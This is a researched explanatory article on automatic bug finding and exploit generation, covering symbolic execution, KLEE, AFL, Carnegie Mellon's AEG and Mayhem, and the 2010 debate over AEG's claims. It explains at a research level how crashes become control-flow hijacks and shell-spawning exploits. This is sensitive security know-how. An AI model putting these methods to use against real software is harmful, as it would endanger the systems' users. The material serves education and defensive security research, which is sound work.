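# The automatic exploit generation research behind DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge

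## Finding bugs by symbolic execution and by fuzzing

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines, in 2013 and held the final in August 2016. Each machine had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove they were real and repair them without human help. Researchers had developed two ways of finding bugs automatically, symbolic execution and fuzzing.

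Many serious security flaws are cases of memory corruption, in which input can overwrite or read memory that the program did not intend. The following function, in the language C, contains one:

```c
void read_record(unsigned char *in) {
    char name[8];
    int len = in[1] + 1;
    if (in[0] == 'N') {
        if (len < 64)
            memcpy(name, in + 2, len);
    }
}
```

The first byte of the input gives the type of a record, and the second gives the length of a name. The function adds one to that length for an end marker and copies the name into a buffer of eight bytes. The programmer set the limit at 64, so a name of thirty characters runs past the end of the buffer. This is a buffer overflow, and it usually just crashes the program. On common processors, however, the memory beyond such a buffer also holds the address where the program continues after the function ends. An attacker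 who overwrites it with an address of their choosing achieves a control-flow hijack. An exploit is an input that uses a flaw to produce an effect the attacker wants, such as this one, rather than just a crash.

This mistake is easy to spot in the source code but much harder to see in the binary, the compiled program, which lacks the source's variable names, types and structure. Still, the condition for an overflow can be written as a simple formula: the first byte equals "N", and the second byte plus one is greater than 8 and less than 64. A constraint solver (or SMT solver) is a program that finds values satisfying such a formula or shows that none exist. Here it could return "N" for the first byte and 8 for the second.

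### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution derives such formulas by running the program on unknowns instead of fixed input. The technique dates from the mid-1970s, according to *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016). In the example, the two input bytes become the symbols b₀ and b₁, each of which can take any value from 0 to 255. When the program computes `len`, the engine stores the expression b₁ + 1 instead of a number.

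At the first `if`, the engine queries the solver and learns that b₀ may or may not equal "N". It therefore forks: it copies the state of the program and follows both directions, adding the matching condition to each copy. The direction on which b₀ equals "N" forks again at the second `if`. Three paths result, each with its own path predicate, the formula that an input must satisfy to follow that path:

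- b₀ ≠ "N" (the function returns at once)
- b₀ = "N" and b₁ + 1 ≥ 64 (the function rejects the length)
- b₀ = "N" and b₁ + 1 < 64 (the function copies the name)

Before the copy, the engine adds the overflow condition, b₁ + 1 > 8, to the third path predicate and sends the formula to the solver. The solver finds a solution, which the engine writes out as a test input: "N", a byte with the value 8, and nine further bytes. A tester can run the original program on that input and see it fail. Random guessing would also find this bug, since about one pair of bytes in 1,200 triggers it. But each further condition on the path makes a correct guess less likely, while making the solver's formula only slightly longer.

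The difficulty is the number of paths, which can double at each branch that depends on the input. This is known as path explosion. Twenty independent branches in sequence give 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, and thirty give over a billion. Loops are worse, because each pass through a loop whose length depends on the input adds another branch, and a loop with no upper limit yields infinitely many paths. An engine can therefore realistically explore every path only in small programs. In larger ones, it has to choose which paths to follow and may miss the one with the bug.

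Engines also differ in how they keep track of paths. Online execution holds all the unfinished paths in memory and advances them side by side, as in the example above. It never repeats an instruction, but the stored states can exhaust the machine's memory. Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") follows one path at a time. It runs the program on an actual input, say "N" followed by 3, and records the run's path predicate, b₀ = "N" and b₁ + 1 < 64. It then negates one of the conditions and solves again. Negating the second yields an input with b₁ of at least 63, which leads down the path that rejects the length. Concolic execution uses little memory, but Baldoni and colleagues point out that each run usually restarts the program from the beginning and so repeats much of the work. Mayhem, a 2012 system, combines the two methods to avoid both problems.

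### KLEE

By the mid-2000s researchers had shown that symbolic execution could find bugs in a few hand-picked programs. It was less clear whether it would work on ordinary software, because of path explosion and because real programs constantly read files, arguments and other outside data. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler tested this in *KLEE* (2008) with an online engine of the same name, built at Stanford University. KLEE takes source code that the user has compiled into the intermediate instructions of LLVM, a compiler framework. It aims to reach every line and to check at each dangerous operation whether any possible input causes an error.

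KLEE uses models to handle data from outside the program. The user specifies the number and size of the symbolic command-line arguments and files. When the program reads from a symbolic file, the model supplies unknown bytes, but when it opens an ordinary file, KLEE passes the request to the real operating system. If the program opens a file whose name is unknown, KLEE forks once for each symbolic file and once more for the case where the file doesn't exist. The models cover about 40 system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, in about 2,500 lines of C code. KLEE can also simulate failures of these calls, such as a write to a full disk, to reach error-handling code that ordinary tests seldom run.

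KLEE spent most of its running time in the constraint solver, so much of the engineering went into avoiding solver queries. The two most important measures were splitting formulas and reusing results. KLEE splits a path predicate into independent parts, so that a query about the variable *i* leaves out conditions that concern only *k*. It also stores earlier results and reuses them on related formulas. A set of conditions with no solution still has none when more conditions are added, and a solution to a set still works when some of its conditions are removed. In a trial on a large sample of programs, the two measures together cut the average number of solver queries from 13,717 to 699 and the running time from 300 seconds to 20. Either measure alone saved less than half of the time, because stored results match far more often after KLEE has split the formulas.

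This reduces the work needed for each path but not the number of paths. With one gigabyte of memory, KLEE's peak number of states averaged over 51,000 per program. KLEE alternates between two strategies for choosing which state to run next. One starts at the top of the tree of forks and picks a random branch at each fork, which prevents a single loop that produces thousands of states from taking up all of KLEE's time. The other favours states close to code that no test has reached.

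Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on all 89 programs of GNU Coreutils, the basic command-line tools of many Unix systems, for about an hour each. The tests it generated covered on average 90.9% of the lines in each program, with a median of 94.7%. The developers' own test suite, built up over fifteen years, averaged 68.4% with a median of 72.5%. Testing every program kept the researchers from selecting favourable cases, although they did enlarge the symbolic inputs for eight programs with disappointing results and edited one program to shrink a buffer. Higher coverage does not by itself mean more thorough testing, because the developers' tests usually check that a program's output is correct, whereas KLEE in these runs looked only for crashes and similar low-level errors.

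The bugs KLEE found are perhaps the better evidence. Ten were in Coreutils, and three of those had been there since at least 1992. One was in `pr`, which lays out text for printing. To calculate how many spaces a tab needs, `pr` divides the current position by the tab width and uses the remainder, on the assumption that it is never negative. Backspaces in the text can make both the position and the remainder negative. For a tab width of T, `pr` may then write up to 2T − 1 characters into a buffer of size T. KLEE covered backspaces because the path predicate allowed them, whereas a human reviewer would have to think of them. Across 452 programs, including Coreutils, KLEE found 56 serious bugs.

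These were small programs with source code available, mostly between 2,000 and 6,000 executable lines, including the library code they use. KLEE later became the engine inside AEG (2011), which also worked from source. Evidence on large binaries comes from Microsoft, where SAGE applied concolic execution to Windows applications. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid and colleagues, 2008) reported that SAGE detected a serious flaw in the handling of animated cursors that extensive random testing and static analysis had missed. SAGE negates every condition along a recorded path in turn, not just the last, so one slow run yields many new inputs. In one example from *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2013), SAGE traced a large Office application through some 1.5 billion instructions and produced 2,980 new tests in about an hour. The same paper, written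 by SAGE's own developers, reported that SAGE found roughly one third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft typically ran SAGE last, so its other tools had generally already missed these bugs.

### Fuzzing with feedback: AFL

A fuzzer runs the program on very many altered inputs and watches for crashes, without the formulas that symbolic execution uses. The simplest version alters valid files at random, a crude method that has still found thousands of security bugs. Its main weakness is that a run that doesn't crash contributes nothing to the next one. Coverage-guided fuzzing addresses this by keeping each altered input that reaches new code and altering it further.

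The best-known tool of this type is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), by the security researcher Michal Zalewski. According to the *Historical Notes* that the successor project AFL++ still distributes, his main inspiration was Tavis Ormandy's 2007 experiments, which used code coverage to choose good starting files. AFL's *ChangeLog* (2019) dates version 0.21b, the "initial public release", to 12 November 2013. Zalewski's mailing-list message of 3 December 2013, *bugs in IJG jpeg6b & libjpeg-turbo*, supports this date, since it linked to AFL as the tool behind two flaws he had found in widely used image libraries. His "official" announcement, *(kind of) new tool*, followed in August 2014. AFL thus became public in the year DARPA announced its contest, although several of the features described below arrived in later versions.

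AFL starts work when the user compiles the program. As Zalewski's technical notes on AFL explain, it inserts a few instructions at every branch point and gives each point a random number. Whenever execution reaches a branch point, the inserted code combines its number with that of the previous one and uses the result as a position in a table of 64 kilobytes:

```
position = current XOR previous
table[position] = table[position] + 1
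previous = current shifted right by one bit
```

Each byte of the table therefore counts how often the program went from one particular branch point to another. The shift in the last line keeps a move from A to B distinct from a move from B to A. Different transitions sometimes share a byte, but in a program with 10,000 branch points only about 7% of transitions do. The table is small enough for AFL to check in microseconds.

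After each run, AFL compares the table with what it has seen in earlier runs. It sorts the number of times each transition occurred into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If an input triggers a new transition, or puts a known one in a new bucket, AFL adds the input to the queue, the collection of files from which it makes later mutations. A block of code that runs twice instead of once can therefore count as a discovery, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not. AFL also discards an input that only combines known transitions in a new order, even if the program has never taken that path as a whole. Symbolic execution would treat it as a separate path with its own predicate, so AFL avoids path explosion by discarding such inputs.

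AFL makes simple mutations to each file in the queue. It starts with a fixed series of changes, flipping bits in sequence, adding and subtracting small integers, and inserting values that often cause trouble, such as 0, 1 and the largest possible integer. It then tries random combinations of changes, including insertions and deletions, and finally splices different files together. AFL does not analyse what the program does with the input to choose these mutations, so its only guidance comes from how it selects files for the queue.

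Zalewski measured how much this guidance helps by testing it on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to text files. He started each run from a dummy text file.

| Guidance | Code blocks reached | Transitions reached |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind fuzzing, comparable number of cycles) | 228 | 265 |
| New blocks only | 855 | 1,130 |
| New transitions | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| New transitions and hit counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 |

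This test covered a single program and was run by the tool's own author, so the exact ratios are only a rough guide, but the gap between blind and guided fuzzing is very wide. Zalewski gave a more vivid demonstration in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), where he used AFL to fuzz an image decoder, starting from a text file containing only the word "hello". AFL soon found that changing the first byte to hexadecimal ff made the decoder run slightly different code, so it kept that file. It then found that changing the second byte to d8 got further into the decoder's code. Every JPEG file starts with those two bytes. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had produced a valid image, blank and three pixels wide.

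### Where each method gets stuck

The JPEG experiment worked because the decoder examines its input in small steps, and each correct byte let AFL reach new code. A comparison of four bytes at once with a single exact value has no such steps. A blind guess succeeds once in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, tries, and AFL cannot distinguish a guess with three correct bytes from one with none. At a thousand runs per second, that would take around fifty days. A constraint solver can solve the same check easily. Bounimova and colleagues give the example of a program that fails if its 32-bit input *x* satisfies x + 3 = 13, for which the solver returns 10.

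Zalewski acknowledged this limit, but in *afl-fuzz: nobody expects CDATA sections in XML* (2014) he described his surprise when AFL produced some four-byte values that should have been out of its reach. Later fuzzers have eased the limit further. AFL++ can record the values that a program compares its input with, then try them at different places in the file. This requires no solver, but according to the AFL++ guide *fuzzing in depth*, it works well only if the program has not transformed the input before the comparison.

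Solvers have trouble with checksums and long loops. To pass a checksum, an input must contain a number that matches one calculated from all its other bytes. The path predicate then holds one large formula that ties every byte to every other, and if the calculation is non-linear, the solver may never finish. Fuzzing also handles checksums badly, since almost any mutation makes the number wrong. The two methods differ more on long loops. A loop that makes one yes-or-no decision about each of a thousand input bytes has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths. AFL runs the loop at close to the program's normal speed and records a handful of transitions with their approximate counts.

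Practitioners disagreed about which weakness mattered more. AFL's README describes symbolic and concolic execution as promising in experiments but too slow and unreliable to be a "viable alternative" to simple fuzzing. In November 2014 Zalewski wrote that tools able to solve hard checks quickly and reliably across diverse software were "probably still years away". SAGE's record at Microsoft suggests that he was too pessimistic, at least for a company that could devote hundreds of machines to the task. The two methods fail on different programs, which is a good reason to use both, and teams in the Cyber Grand Challenge later built systems that combined them.

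Fuzzing has since attracted more of the research. *Registered Report: Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (2022) describes a consensus in industry and academia on improving AFL. AFL's repository has been read-only since March 2024, but development continues in AFL++, whose recent *Changelog* entries include fixes for Apple's M4 computers. KLEE is still available as an open-source research tool.

KLEE and AFL find inputs that make a program fail, but they don't produce exploits. It is often unclear whether an attacker could do anything more with the failure. AFL has a mode for investigating this, which mutates a crashing input and keeps only the variants that still crash. A human then has to review the results, but the machines in DARPA's contest had to work without human help.

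## From a bug to a working exploit, given source code: AEG

AEG, a system from David Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University, searches a program's source code for bugs and tries to build a working exploit for each one it finds. The group presented it in February 2011. By then, researchers had automated parts of this work, starting from either a software patch or a crash.

### Starting from a patch or a crash

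A patch often repairs a flaw by adding a check on the input, so an input that fails the new check will probably trigger the flaw in the old version. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes a system built on this idea. An off-the-shelf tool compares the old and new binaries and lists the added checks. For each check, the system works out the formula that an input must satisfy to reach the check and fail it, and a constraint solver looks for such an input. The system then runs the old program on that input to confirm that something goes wrong.

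The worked example uses a flaw in Internet Explorer. The program reads a number and reserves that much memory plus two bytes if the number is even, or plus three if it is odd. A 32-bit number wraps around to zero after 2³² − 1, so for the three largest inputs the sum comes out as 0 or 2, and the program reserves almost no memory. The patch checks that the sum is larger than the input. Only those three inputs fail this check, and the solver can find one directly. The method doesn't work for patches that add no check, such as one that only enlarges a buffer.

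The system produced inputs that triggered flaws in five Microsoft programs. In lecture slides, Brumley (2011) gave times of 29 to 456 seconds. Three of the flaws could lead to a control-flow hijack, one disclosed information and one allowed a denial of service. Brumley and colleagues warned that attackers who received a patch early could attack everyone still waiting for it, since it took about a day for 80% of computers to check for a new Windows update. However, they counted any input that violated a chosen safety rule as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program.

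Sean Heelan's Oxford master's thesis, *Automatic Generation of Control Flow Hijacking Exploits for Software Vulnerabilities* (2009), describes a tool for turning a crash into a hijack. The user supplies an input that crashes the program and the code the attacker wants to run. The tool traces how the input's bytes move through memory and records the conditions they have to meet along the way. It then adds the requirement that the program continue in the attacker's code, and a solver looks for a version of the input that meets all the conditions. The tool covers crashes in which the input overwrites a return address, a stored function pointer, or the destination of a later write to memory. It could cope with address randomisation, in which the operating system places parts of a program at unpredictable addresses on each run, but Heelan assumed that no other defences were active.

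### Two conditions for an exploit

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, joined the search for bugs to the construction of exploits. They defined an exploit as an input ε that makes two formulas true at once:

```
Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true
```

The bug predicate, Π_bug, is the path predicate of a run that breaks a safety rule, for example by writing outside a buffer. The exploit predicate, Π_exploit, describes what the attacker wants to happen next, which in the group's tests was to get a shell, a command prompt for running other programs. Π_exploit therefore requires that the attacker's code is intact in memory and that the processor will jump to it.

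AEG can derive the bug predicate from source code, but the exploit predicate also depends on details found only in the running binary. Avgerinos and colleagues give the example of a program that copies 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer. This is a bug in the source, but compilers commonly round the buffer up to 16 bytes, which makes the copy harmless. If an overflow does reach the return address, the attacker still needs to know how far that address is from the buffer and where in memory the injected code will be. The compiler determines the distance, and the code's location can change with something as minor as the length of the command used to start the program.

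AEG therefore uses both the source code and the binary. It looks for bugs in the source, where named variables and buffers make the analysis faster, and gets the addresses the exploit needs from the binary.

### The six stages

The paper's main example is `iwconfig`, a Linux tool of about 3,400 lines for configuring wireless network devices. It copies the name of a device from the command line into a 32-byte buffer without checking the length. AEG handles it in six stages:

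1. **Preprocessing.** The user compiles the source twice, once into the binary that AEG will attack and once into the LLVM instructions that KLEE can run.
2. **Source analysis.** AEG finds the largest fixed-size buffer in the program and makes the symbolic input at least 10% longer.
3. **Bug finding.** A modified version of KLEE explores paths until one breaks a safety rule. In `iwconfig`, the bug predicate states that the user gives one argument, that the program fails to look up a wireless device of that name, and that the name is longer than 32 bytes.
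4. **Binary analysis.** AEG solves the bug predicate for one concrete input, runs the binary on it and stops in the vulnerable function. There it reads the address of the buffer, the location of the return address and the contents of the memory in between.
5. **Exploit generation.** AEG uses these facts to write the exploit predicate: the return address must equal the address of the attacker's code, and the memory at that address must contain the code. It then joins this to the bug predicate.
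6. **Verification.** The solver looks for an input that satisfies the combined formula. If it finds one, AEG runs the binary on it and checks that a shell opens. If there is no solution, AEG tries a different piece of attack code from a stored set of about 20, and eventually goes back to searching for bugs.

For `iwconfig` this can take as little as half a second. The tool runs with full administrator rights, so the shell has them too.

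Sometimes an overflow also destroys values that the function still needs. In the program `htget`, a function uses one of its arguments after the overflow but before it returns. If the overflow has garbled that argument, the program crashes before the hijack. AEG therefore adds the condition that the overflow ends at the return address. If this leaves too little room, AEG can instead overwrite the values with the copies it recorded in stage 4. Avgerinos and colleagues call this stack restoration.

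### Preconditions

Bug finding is the stage that suffers from path explosion. The paper illustrates this with a copy loop, slightly simplified here:

```c
void process_input(char input[42]) {
    char buf[20];
    int i = 0;
    while (input[i] != 0) {
        buf[i] = input[i];
        i++;
    }
}
```

The loop copies text until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end. With 42 symbolic bytes, ordinary symbolic execution forks each time it tests the loop condition. In one copy of the state, which the paper calls an "interpreter", the first byte is zero. In another, the first byte is not zero but the second is, and so on, until there are 42 interpreters, one for each possible length of the text. Half of them, for lengths of 0 to 20, cannot overflow the buffer.

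AEG avoids this by imposing a precondition before it starts. Here it would require that every byte up to a chosen length is non-zero and the next byte is zero. The precondition determines the outcome of each test in the loop, so a single interpreter executes the entire copy.

AEG has four settings: no precondition, a known length, a known prefix (such as the fixed bytes at the start of every PNG image) and a fully known input. The last of these amounts to concolic execution, and it lets AEG start from an existing crash, as Heelan's tool does. The paper compares their costs on a program that has N branches, then a loop that copies an input of S bytes, then M more branches. Each branch tests a different byte. With five branches on either side of the loop, an input of 42 bytes and a known prefix of P = 3 bytes, the formulas give:

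| Precondition | Interpreters in the worst case | N = M = 5, S = 42, P = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2ᴺ · S · 2ᴹ | 43,008 |
| Known length | 2ᴺ · 2ᴹ | 1,024 |
| Known prefix | 2ᴺ⁻ᴾ · (S − P) · 2ᴹ | 4,992 |
| Fully known input | 1 | 1 |

Knowing the length excludes only one of the 256 possible values of each byte, but it cuts the number of interpreters by a factor of 42 because it removes every fork in the loop. Knowing three bytes exactly excludes far more inputs but leaves almost five times as many interpreters as knowing the length. A precondition's effectiveness therefore depends on how many forks it removes. Neither precondition prevents path explosion on the branches it leaves open.

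A precondition is safe if every possible exploit satisfies it. Avgerinos and colleagues accept stricter preconditions, which save more time but may miss exploits. For example, a search limited to inputs with valid PNG headers will never find a flaw that only a malformed header triggers.

### Which path to try first

AEG ranks the remaining paths by two rules. The first, buggy-path-first, gives priority to a path that already contains a harmless bug, on the theory that a programmer who has made one mistake with a buffer will probably make another. This helped with `tipxd`, which reserves one byte too few for the name of a configuration file. That mistake is not exploitable, but further along the same path the program passes the name to a logging function as a format string, a template whose special codes the function carries out. Some of these codes write to memory, so an attacker who controls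 the template can hijack the program. According to the paper, KLEE would have reported the first bug and stopped.

The other rule, loop exhaustion, gives priority to the interpreter that has gone through a loop the most times, because overflowing a 512-byte buffer, for example, takes more than 512 iterations. Tools designed for high coverage often stop after perhaps three iterations, since further ones seldom reach new code. To keep a loop from taking up most of the search, AEG can run a single interpreter through it and give all the others in the same loop the lowest priority.

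### Results

AEG generated 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs. Fourteen of the exploits used stack overflows like the one in `iwconfig`, and two used format strings. Two of the flaws, in `htget` and the scripting tool `expect`, were previously unknown. Exploiting either one required control of the program's environment variables, which are settings it receives when it starts. Avgerinos and colleagues conceded that most attacks of this kind are "not terribly exciting".

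Exploits took an average of 114.6 seconds to generate, but half took less than 16 seconds. The mail server `xmail` raised the average considerably because its exploit took over 21 minutes.

Ten of the exploits required no hints from the user. Four of these needed no precondition, and six needed a length that AEG determined automatically. For another five, the user had to supply part of the input's format, such as the "@" sign in the input to `xmail`. The last, for the web server `corehttp`, needed a nearly complete request, because AEG otherwise got stuck on where to put spaces and line breaks.

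Plain KLEE found only the `iwconfig` bug. AEG found more because the group added roughly 5,000 lines of code to KLEE, including the preconditions, the ranking rules and models of more input sources, such as network connections. In a separate test with a limit of 10,000 seconds per program, the length precondition alone nearly tripled the number of exploitable bugs AEG found.

The choice of programs limits what these numbers can show. Avgerinos and colleagues took all 14 from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so they knew in advance that each contained a serious flaw. They did not report how many programs AEG failed on, so a success rate cannot be calculated. AEG also needed source code, and the group did not try to defeat address randomisation or non-executable memory, a defence that stops the processor from running code in areas meant for data.

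The group once used AEG on a program without having its source code. In a 2010 hacking competition, they ran the binary through a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code, and corrected a few errors by hand. AEG then produced an exploit in under a minute.

### Did AEG automate only trivial cases?

The paper circulated before the conference and drew a sharp response from professional exploit writers. On 10 December 2010, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity posted a critique on the mailing list Dailydave. The post is signed only "dave", but Aitel (2010) continued the discussion under his full name five days later. In the first post, he wrote that the paper "automates some trivial exploitation problems" and then announces that it has changed the world. He objected most to the introduction, which stated that practical exploit generation "fundamentally changes the perceived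 capabilities of attackers".

Miller (2010) replied the same day with a list of what made the problem trivial. He wrote that AEG required source code and could not handle address randomisation, non-executable memory, stack canaries (secret values that reveal when an overflow has reached the return address) or overflows on the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs. The list is largely accurate, and the paper had put several of these items out of scope. Miller was slightly too harsh about randomisation, since one of AEG's techniques works when only the stack's address is randomised. Even so, an attacker facing the full set of defences could not have relied on AEG, so the experiments do not support the introduction's claim about attackers.

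Heelan, who by then also worked at Immunity, was just as critical. He wrote in *Misleading the Public for Fun and Profit* (2010) that beginners in the company's most basic class produced exploits of this quality within a couple of days. He also raised two technical objections, which have held up well.

Supporting heap overflows was harder than Avgerinos and colleagues had suggested when they called it a "straight-forward extension". What lies next to a buffer on the heap depends on which pieces of memory the program has requested and released so far, so an attacker usually has to find other inputs that rearrange the heap first. Because the path that triggers the bug contains no information about those inputs, no solver can derive them from the path predicate. The abstract of Heelan's later doctoral thesis, *Greybox automatic exploit generation for heap overflows in language interpreters*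 (2020), still described exploit generation for such overflows in language interpreters as "a largely open problem".

The other objection, which Aitel shared, concerned stack restoration. If an overwritten value is a heap pointer, its correct value can change from run to run, so a copy recorded earlier may point to the wrong place. The paper offers no solution.

The charge of triviality fits the individual exploits better than the system. Aitel pointed to earlier tools that also automated simple exploits, such as Byakugan, which searches a crashed program's memory for pieces of the input. But as Heelan's own master's thesis noted, Byakugan ignores the conditions a program places on its input, so it cannot determine which bytes are safe to change. It also needs someone to find the crash first. For ten of its exploits, AEG went from source code to a verified shell without any hints. On the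 same mailing list, Vanegue (2010) called the paper "high quality formal research" by people who had overestimated its practical impact, and the evidence best supports that verdict.

### The authors' later case

The group initially dismissed the criticism. According to Heelan's post of 16 December 2010, it answered his emailed technical questions only by offering a phone call. It made a more considered case in *Automatic Exploit Generation* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2014), an article in *Communications of the ACM* that puts the emphasis on defenders. Ubuntu Linux alone had more than 103,000 open bug reports in January 2013, and a working exploit proves that a particular bug deserves priority.

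The group ran a crude fuzzing script on 1,168 programs from Debian Linux and found 52 distinct bugs in about 13 minutes. The researchers judged by hand that five of these allowed a control-flow hijack. Mayhem, their later system for binaries, generated exploits for four of the five, each in 28 seconds or less. It failed on the fifth because a single redundant condition overwhelmed the solver. This experiment is better evidence of usefulness than the 2011 results because it includes the failures. But five bugs is a small sample, and Mayhem started from known crashes, so the experiment did not test its ability to find bugs. A failed attempt also does not prove that a bug is harmless.

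The article also addresses part of Miller's list. The group's related work could adapt an existing exploit to get past both address randomisation and non-executable memory if the program kept at least 20 kilobytes of code at fixed addresses, as many Windows and Linux programs did at the time. However, the authors now agreed with their critics that heap overflows on modern systems "pose difficult challenges". They described the overall problem as "far from being solved" and said that tools could typically handle buffer overflows in programs the size of common Linux utilities.

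In a post about his doctoral thesis, Heelan later argued that all these systems, including his own 2009 work, share a more basic limit. They try to turn a crashing input into an exploit in one step. Human experts treat the crash as a starting point, often discard most of the original input, and write what amounts to a small program with several stages. Heelan's later system, Gollum, therefore splits the task into stages and uses methods inspired by fuzzing for each. He tested it on ten known flaws in the PHP and Python interpreters. He still thought the one-step method could work on programs with few defences, such as those on many cheap internet-connected devices.

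## Exploit generation on compiled programs: Mayhem

AEG needed a program's source code, which most users never see. *Automatic Exploit Generation* points out that users do have the binary, so a tool that works on binaries would let them check software without relying on its developer. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) presented such a tool, Mayhem, from the same Carnegie Mellon group. A DARPA grant to CyLab, the university's security institute, helped fund the research.

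Like AEG, Mayhem combines a path predicate with an exploit predicate. But AEG's search relied on buffer sizes from the source code, and a binary refers to memory only by address and doesn't record where each buffer ends. Mayhem's user therefore has to specify the length of the input, and Mayhem looks for the consequences of an overflow rather than the overflow itself. It checks whether the destination of a jump depends on the input and whether a format string contains input bytes.

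Binaries also need many more instructions to do the same work. On `iwconfig`, AEG executed 10,876 LLVM instructions, while Mayhem executed 394,876 machine instructions. Machine instructions are hard to describe exactly, too. For almost a year, the group kept finding mistakes in its model of x86 bit-shift instructions.

### Two processes

Symbolic execution simulates each instruction in software, which is far slower than running it on the processor. Most instructions don't need to be simulated, because the data they handle doesn't depend on the input. The web server `orzHttpd`, for example, executes millions of instructions to set itself up before anyone can connect.

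Mayhem therefore divides the work between two processes. The first runs the program natively and performs taint analysis, marking the input bytes and every value computed from them as tainted. It sends only the blocks of instructions that handle tainted data to the second process, which executes them symbolically. When the program reaches a branch that depends on the input, the first process pauses. The second uses the constraint solver to determine which directions are possible, forks if both are, and sends the first the path to run next. Each path has its own copy of the program's memory and files, so a file written on one path does not appear on another.

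In a sample of 24 Linux programs, over 95% of instructions were untainted, and skipping them made Mayhem about eight times faster on average. In `iwconfig`, only 2,200 of the 394,876 instructions handled tainted data.

### Hybrid execution

Mayhem's hybrid execution alternates between online and concolic execution to limit both memory use and repeated work:

1. Mayhem explores paths online until it reaches a limit on memory or on the number of paths.
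2. It then stops forking in memory and saves paths to disk as checkpoints. A checkpoint contains the path predicate and other symbolic data, but not the contents of the program's memory, so it takes up only about 30 kilobytes on average.
3. When the paths still in memory have finished, Mayhem chooses a checkpoint and solves its path predicate for one concrete input.
4. It runs the program natively on that input up to the point where the path stopped, restores the symbolic data and continues online.

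In the earlier `read_record` example, a checkpoint at the second `if` would store the predicate b₀ = "N", and any input beginning with that letter would bring the program back to that point. The program would rerun its earlier instructions at close to native speed, without symbolic execution.

Cha and colleagues timed Mayhem at the two extremes on `echo`, a Coreutils program that prints its arguments, with six symbolic bytes of input. When memory could hold at least 128 paths, Mayhem never needed a checkpoint and explored every path in about 25 seconds. When memory could hold only one, it had to save a checkpoint at every fork and took 1,400 seconds. The group treated this second case as equivalent to concolic, or "offline", execution.

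However, repeated execution accounted for only a little over a quarter of the offline time. Most of the difference came from Pin, the tool Mayhem uses to monitor running programs. Pin stores code it has already processed, and can reuse far more of this code when Mayhem switches between paths within a single run. A system built on a different tool might show a much smaller difference.

The more relevant comparison is between hybrid and offline execution on a program with too many paths to hold in memory. In one-hour runs on MiniShare, a Windows program with a graphical interface, hybrid execution was ten times faster than offline execution. Cha and colleagues reported speedups ranging from two to ten times.

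### Reading from an unknown address

Programs often use input as a position in a table. A function that converts text to lower case may look up each character in a table of 256 entries, and compilers turn many `switch` statements into tables of addresses. When the position is symbolic, the engine can't determine which memory cell the program will read.

Earlier systems usually either picked a single possible address and ignored the rest, or let the address refer to any cell in memory. Picking a single address keeps formulas simple but can rule out the input an exploit needs. Allowing any address preserves every possibility but produces formulas that take much longer to solve. The first version of Mayhem always picked a single address and missed about 40% of the exploits in the group's tests. This method can fail, for instance, when a program uses a lookup table to convert its input to lower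 case before storing it. An exploit then has to contain bytes that become the attacker's code after the conversion, and the solver can find them only if the formula includes the table.

Mayhem's final design, index-based memory, is a compromise that still fixes each write to one address but lets reads stay symbolic within a limited range. To find the lower end of the range, Mayhem uses the solver to check whether the address could lie in the lower half of memory on the current path. If it could, Mayhem searches that half. Otherwise, it searches the upper half. It keeps halving until one value is left, and finds the upper end in the same way. The formula then only has to include the memory between the two ends.

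This binary search took about 54 solver queries per read on average, so Mayhem uses three shortcuts. First, it calculates a rough range from the expression for the address. If the address is 2 × (1 + b), where b is an input byte, it must be an even number from 2 to 512. If the path also requires b to be less than 32, the solver narrows the range to 2–64. Second, Mayhem stores the narrowed range, and when the same rough range comes up again, it checks whether the stored bounds still hold before starting a new search. Third, it recognises formulas that differ only in variable names and reuses the solver's earlier answer.

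The table gives the effect on the time Mayhem took to find a flaw in the web server `atphttpd`:

| Method | Solver queries | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search alone | 217,179 | 1,841 |
| With rough ranges | 49,424 | 437 |
| With stored bounds as well | 10,331 | 187 |
| With reuse of equivalent formulas as well | 242 | 77 |

Cha and colleagues did not expect the last shortcut to always work so well, because it relies on splitting the path predicate into independent parts, as KLEE does.

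Once Mayhem has the range, it looks for straight lines in the table's contents. The lower-case table has 256 entries, but nearly all of them simply return the character's own number. Only the capital letters, numbers 65 to 90, differ, and each of these returns a number 32 higher. Three straight-line pieces therefore describe the whole table:

```
if n < 65:       result = n
else if n < 91:  result = n + 32
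else:            result = n
```

The paper's figure puts the first boundary at 64, but "A" is character 65. Suppose the program needs the result to be "n", which is character 110. The first piece gives no solution, the second gives 78 ("N"), and the third gives 110 ("n"). The solver can find these solutions with simple arithmetic instead of searching 256 entries.

Mayhem arranges the pieces as a balanced tree of if-then-else expressions. On `atphttpd`, Mayhem took 425 seconds with one leaf per table entry and 192 seconds when it merged entries into straight lines. With ordinary symbolic arrays instead of a tree, it found no exploit within the time limit.

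If the range covers 1,024 bytes or more, Mayhem goes back to picking one address. It first checks whether the address could be invalid and, if so, records an input that crashes the program. Next it checks whether the address could point to data the attacker controls and, if so, favors the part of that data with the fewest conditions on it. This selection also helps when an overflow overwrites a pointer that the function still needs. Instead of restoring a recorded value, as AEG did, Mayhem can search for a new one that lets the function finish, although it still needs the input's location in memory.

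### Results and limits

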